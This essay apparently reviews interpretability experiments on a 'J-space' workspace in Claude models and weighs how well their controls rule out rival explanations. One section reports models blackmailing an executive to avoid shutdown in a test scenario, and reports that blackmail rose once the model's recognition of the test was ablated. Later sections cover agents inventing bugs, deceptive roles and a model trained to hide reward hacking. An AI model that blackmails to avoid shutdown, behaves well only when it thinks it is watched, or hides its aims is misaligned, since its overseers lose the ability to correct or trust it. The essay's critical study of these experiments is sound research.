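A workspace should make the same content available to many different processes. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, its language and its continent. The same edit had to produce a different answer to each question, which a direction that only promoted one word could not do. Across 192 trials covering 16 kinds of question, the predicted answer came first in 76 (40%), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

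Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly active in the J-lens, as with number words. Weak activity is a more credible excuse than most, because the experimenters measured it in unedited runs, independently of the failures. But they can't tell whether the model computes small numbers outside the workspace or represents them in the workspace along directions that the J-lens doesn't find.

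They also claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space. For each of eight passages, they swapped the model's representation of the passage's language for that of another, such as Spanish for French, while the model read a question about the passage. After that swap, the model identified the language of a Spanish passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. General damage to the model can't easily explain this pattern. However, the experimenters edited the states only at the words of the question, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage when continuing it. The result is also a single dissociation, since no edit disrupted the continuation and spared the answers.

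A second experiment used line lengths. To break lines of text at the right width, the model has to estimate how many characters each line has. When the experimenters swapped counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, the model's answers about line length changed accordingly, but its line breaks did not. The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence, because no counts had appeared in the J-lens during that task. The swapped coordinates were therefore probably both near zero, and swapping them would hardly have changed the model's state.

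The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks is hard to test. Gurnee and colleagues say that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't. Under that definition, no experiment could find an automatic task that needs the J-space, so the claim that automatic tasks don't need it would have the defect that Popper saw in theories that fit every outcome. The claim can fail only if someone classifies the tasks beforehand on other grounds.

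### Recognising a test

The claim most obviously important for safety has the weakest controls. In a well-known test scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Some models blackmail the executive. Sonnet 4.5 did not, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in the J-lens while it read the emails. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether Sonnet 4.5 held back because it recognised the test.

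They chose 28 words and fragments associated with artificial situations, including "scenario", "mock" and "testing", and removed the corresponding directions from the middle layers at every word. They collected 30 responses to each of six versions of the scenario. The share of responses in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 responses, or 7%.

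The edit almost guaranteed the fall from 71% to 3%, because it removed directions that promote the words a model would use to say such a thing. The rise in blackmail is more informative. If the ablation had made no difference and all 360 responses were independent, all 13 blackmail attempts would have fallen in the ablated half in only about one in 10,000 experiments. Responses to the same prompt aren't fully independent, but the ablation very probably increased blackmail in these scenarios.

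We can be much less certain that the ablation worked by hiding the test from the model. Removing any 28 active directions might weaken the model's restraint, and the main text describes no control edit for this experiment, so we don't know how severely it tested the rival explanation of general damage. Some of the words, such as "sham" and "fake", also relate to falsehood in general, so the edit may have weakened the model's concept of dishonesty. In a different experiment, on how Claude describes its own experiences, Gurnee and colleagues compared J-space ablation with disturbances of equal size and found that the disturbances left the descriptions almost unchanged. A similar comparison here could have removed 28 equally active words with unrelated meanings.

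Another useful control would be to test the ablation on a dangerous request that the model doesn't suspect of being a test. If the ablation works by hiding the test, it should have no effect there. If it instead damages the model generally or weakens its concept of dishonesty, it should still increase misconduct. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognition of the test is one cause of the model's good behaviour, and they stress that the model still refused on ethical grounds in most responses under ablation. Even this moderate conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which supports only the claim that removing these directions increases blackmail.

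### Honesty after training

In the last case, the experimenters changed the J-space by training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect on questions such as what the most honest course of action would be, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They never asked for such reflections when testing the model. They claim that training placed ethical concepts in the J-space and these concepts made the model more honest.

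In one test, the experimenters used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug, and asked the model for a progress report. In the other, they used 100 roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Another model scored the answers from 0 (open disclosure) to 1 (full deception). The experimenters then removed the directions for ethical words that had become more active after training, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

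| Test | Before training | Before, with ablation | After training | After, with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The untrained model is a control for general damage. On the first test, the ablation raised dishonesty only after training, as the claim predicts. On the second, the ablation raised the untrained model's score by 0.10, so more than half of the 0.18 rise after training could be due to general damage.

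The control is also a weaker test than it appears, because training had made these directions more active. Removing them took more out of the trained model's states, so the two ablations had different doses. A matched control would remove directions unrelated to ethics that training had strengthened by a similar amount, but the main text describes none. The reported control also does not rule out the rival explanation that the ablation made an honest answer harder to express. In their general test of J-space ablation, the experimenters spared any word among the model's ten most probable next words. They mention no such precaution here, though an admission might well need words like "truth" and "honestly".

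The table compares the five claims.

| Claim | Main result | Most informative control | Main rival left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The J-space makes concepts reportable | 59% of swaps work, against 5% for the remainder | remainder of the same concept, at equal size | the split selects for effects on words |
| It carries unstated steps | 61% of answers change, against 6% for the remainder with the J-space fixed | same split, plus depth of effect | another copy of the concept that the vector missed |
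| Automatic tasks bypass it | answers follow the swap, but text continuation doesn't | several tasks on the same passage | the model takes the language from the unedited passage |
| Recognising a test restrains blackmail | 0 of 180 becomes 13 of 180 | none described in the main text | general damage, or a weaker concept of dishonesty |
| Trained-in concepts cause honesty | 0.07 becomes 0.22 | same ablation before training | larger dose after training, or loss of the words for an admission |

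Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's role in a mechanism. They call the evidence weak if behaviour changes but the experiment lacks adequate controls, moderate if a targeted intervention has the predicted effect, and stronger if the researchers also test alternative pathways. By this scale, the second claim has the stronger kind of evidence and the fourth has the weak kind, although both predictions came true.

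### What is harder at this scale?

Developers can train a large model to have a known fault, as a partial substitute for a positive control with a known mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 in the J-lens even on unrelated questions, such as one about multiplication. They never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden aim. This is good evidence that the J-lens can detect something about the aim, though the experimenters knew which words to look for. The result doesn't validate the interventions, because knowing what a model was trained to do doesn't reveal how its layers do it.

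A separate problem is that Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders who think of a new rival explanation have to ask the company to test it. Some did so before publication, when Anthropic invited comments. These appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, objected that an early draft hadn't tested for "ignition". In the brain, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness tends to enter the workspace either fully or not at all.

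Anthropic's researchers then ran an experiment that replaced a country's name with a mixture of two names. In the early layers, the state followed the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was close to the state for one country or the other. The prediction could easily have failed, and Dehaene and Naccache treat the result as progress. However, it does little to single out the J-space, because the whole state showed nearly the same sharp change. The experiment also depended on the company's willingness to run it, and a critic who raises an objection after publication may not get a new test.

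Good controls also require many more responses. In the blackmail experiment, each set of directions requires 180 long responses. To compare the chosen set with 20 sets of unrelated words, the experimenters would need 3,600 more. If none of the 20 increased blackmail as much, they could claim a severity of at least 0.86 against the rival explanation that any such set would work as well. Reaching 0.95 would take 59 sets and 10,620 responses. A developer could do this for a few important claims, but probably not for every feature it examines.

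A larger network may also have more ways to compensate for an edit. In the experiments with intermediate steps, when the experimenters edited the remainder, later layers evidently copied much of the edit into the J-space. The experimenters would have overestimated the remainder's own role if they had not also held the J-space fixed. It isn't clear that compensation always grows with size, though, since the largest Pythia model compensated less than the smallest for the loss of its name-retrieving heads.

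### Replication on open models

Researchers can repeat the methods on models with public weights. According to the introduction to Dehaene and colleagues' collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the workspace findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model. Such replications make it less likely that the findings depend on peculiarities of Claude or Anthropic's code. They can't make up for a control missing from an experiment on Claude, because a rival explanation may be true in one model and false in another.

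In the nearest open-model work on recognising tests, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) steered six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters away from classifying a prompt as an evaluation. Steering flipped 27% of classifications on average, ranging from 15.5% in Gemma 3 4B to 41% in Phi-3 Medium. Rewriting the prompts without steering flipped 48%. The study measured how the models classified the prompts, not whether they behaved worse afterwards, so it doesn't replicate the blackmail result.

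Their test is also easy to pass. They used 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as evaluations, so any disturbance that changed an answer would change it in the predicted direction. They describe no comparison with random vectors. Steering "deployment" prompts toward "evaluation" would have been a more severe test.

### Two audits of published claims

Two audits from 2026 suggest that overstated claims are common in the wider literature. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and placed both the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's ranking. The top level, above intervention, is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened on a particular input if some activation had been different. Wording such as "correlates with" counted as the lowest level, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as the highest. In 53.5% of the claims they could score (95% confidence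 interval about 44% to 63%), the wording ranked higher than the method. Overstatement was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications, and seven language models, including Opus, repeated them. Their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate, at 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models were trained on overlapping text and might share the same errors, so agreement doesn't show that they were right. The coding also ignored hedging, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused gaps that rested only on conventional phrases, the figure fell to 47%. They say the result measures how readers could misunderstand the claims, not whether the findings are wrong.

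The audit also doesn't measure severity. It ranks causal scrubbing among the methods that can support the strongest claims, yet scrubbing gave a perfect score to the false hypothesis about the program with the faulty sum. A paper can match its wording to its type of method without ruling out any important rival explanation. Conversely, the audit would count someone who writes "encodes" after a careful set of experiments as overstating the evidence.

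Lin and Liu asked whether papers state the assumptions that link an intervention's effect to a mechanism, such as the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. One coder examined ten papers chosen to represent different methods. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers didn't separate a measure of success, such as the size of a patch's effect, from the causal claim it was used to support, and three separated them only partly. The other two kept them separate, and both were studies of how such measures can mislead.

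Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. They consider this their most robust finding, but it is their least severely tested. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would probably have found no such section even if every paper had one in its main text. The first ten papers provide better evidence, but even if they had been a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to 26% of papers having such a section.

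The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. The number of papers that substituted a measure of success for an argument ranged from 19 to 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Their recommendation, which doesn't depend on these counts, is that authors list each assumption and either test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. For the blackmail experiment, one such finding would be a similar rise after removing 28 unrelated words.
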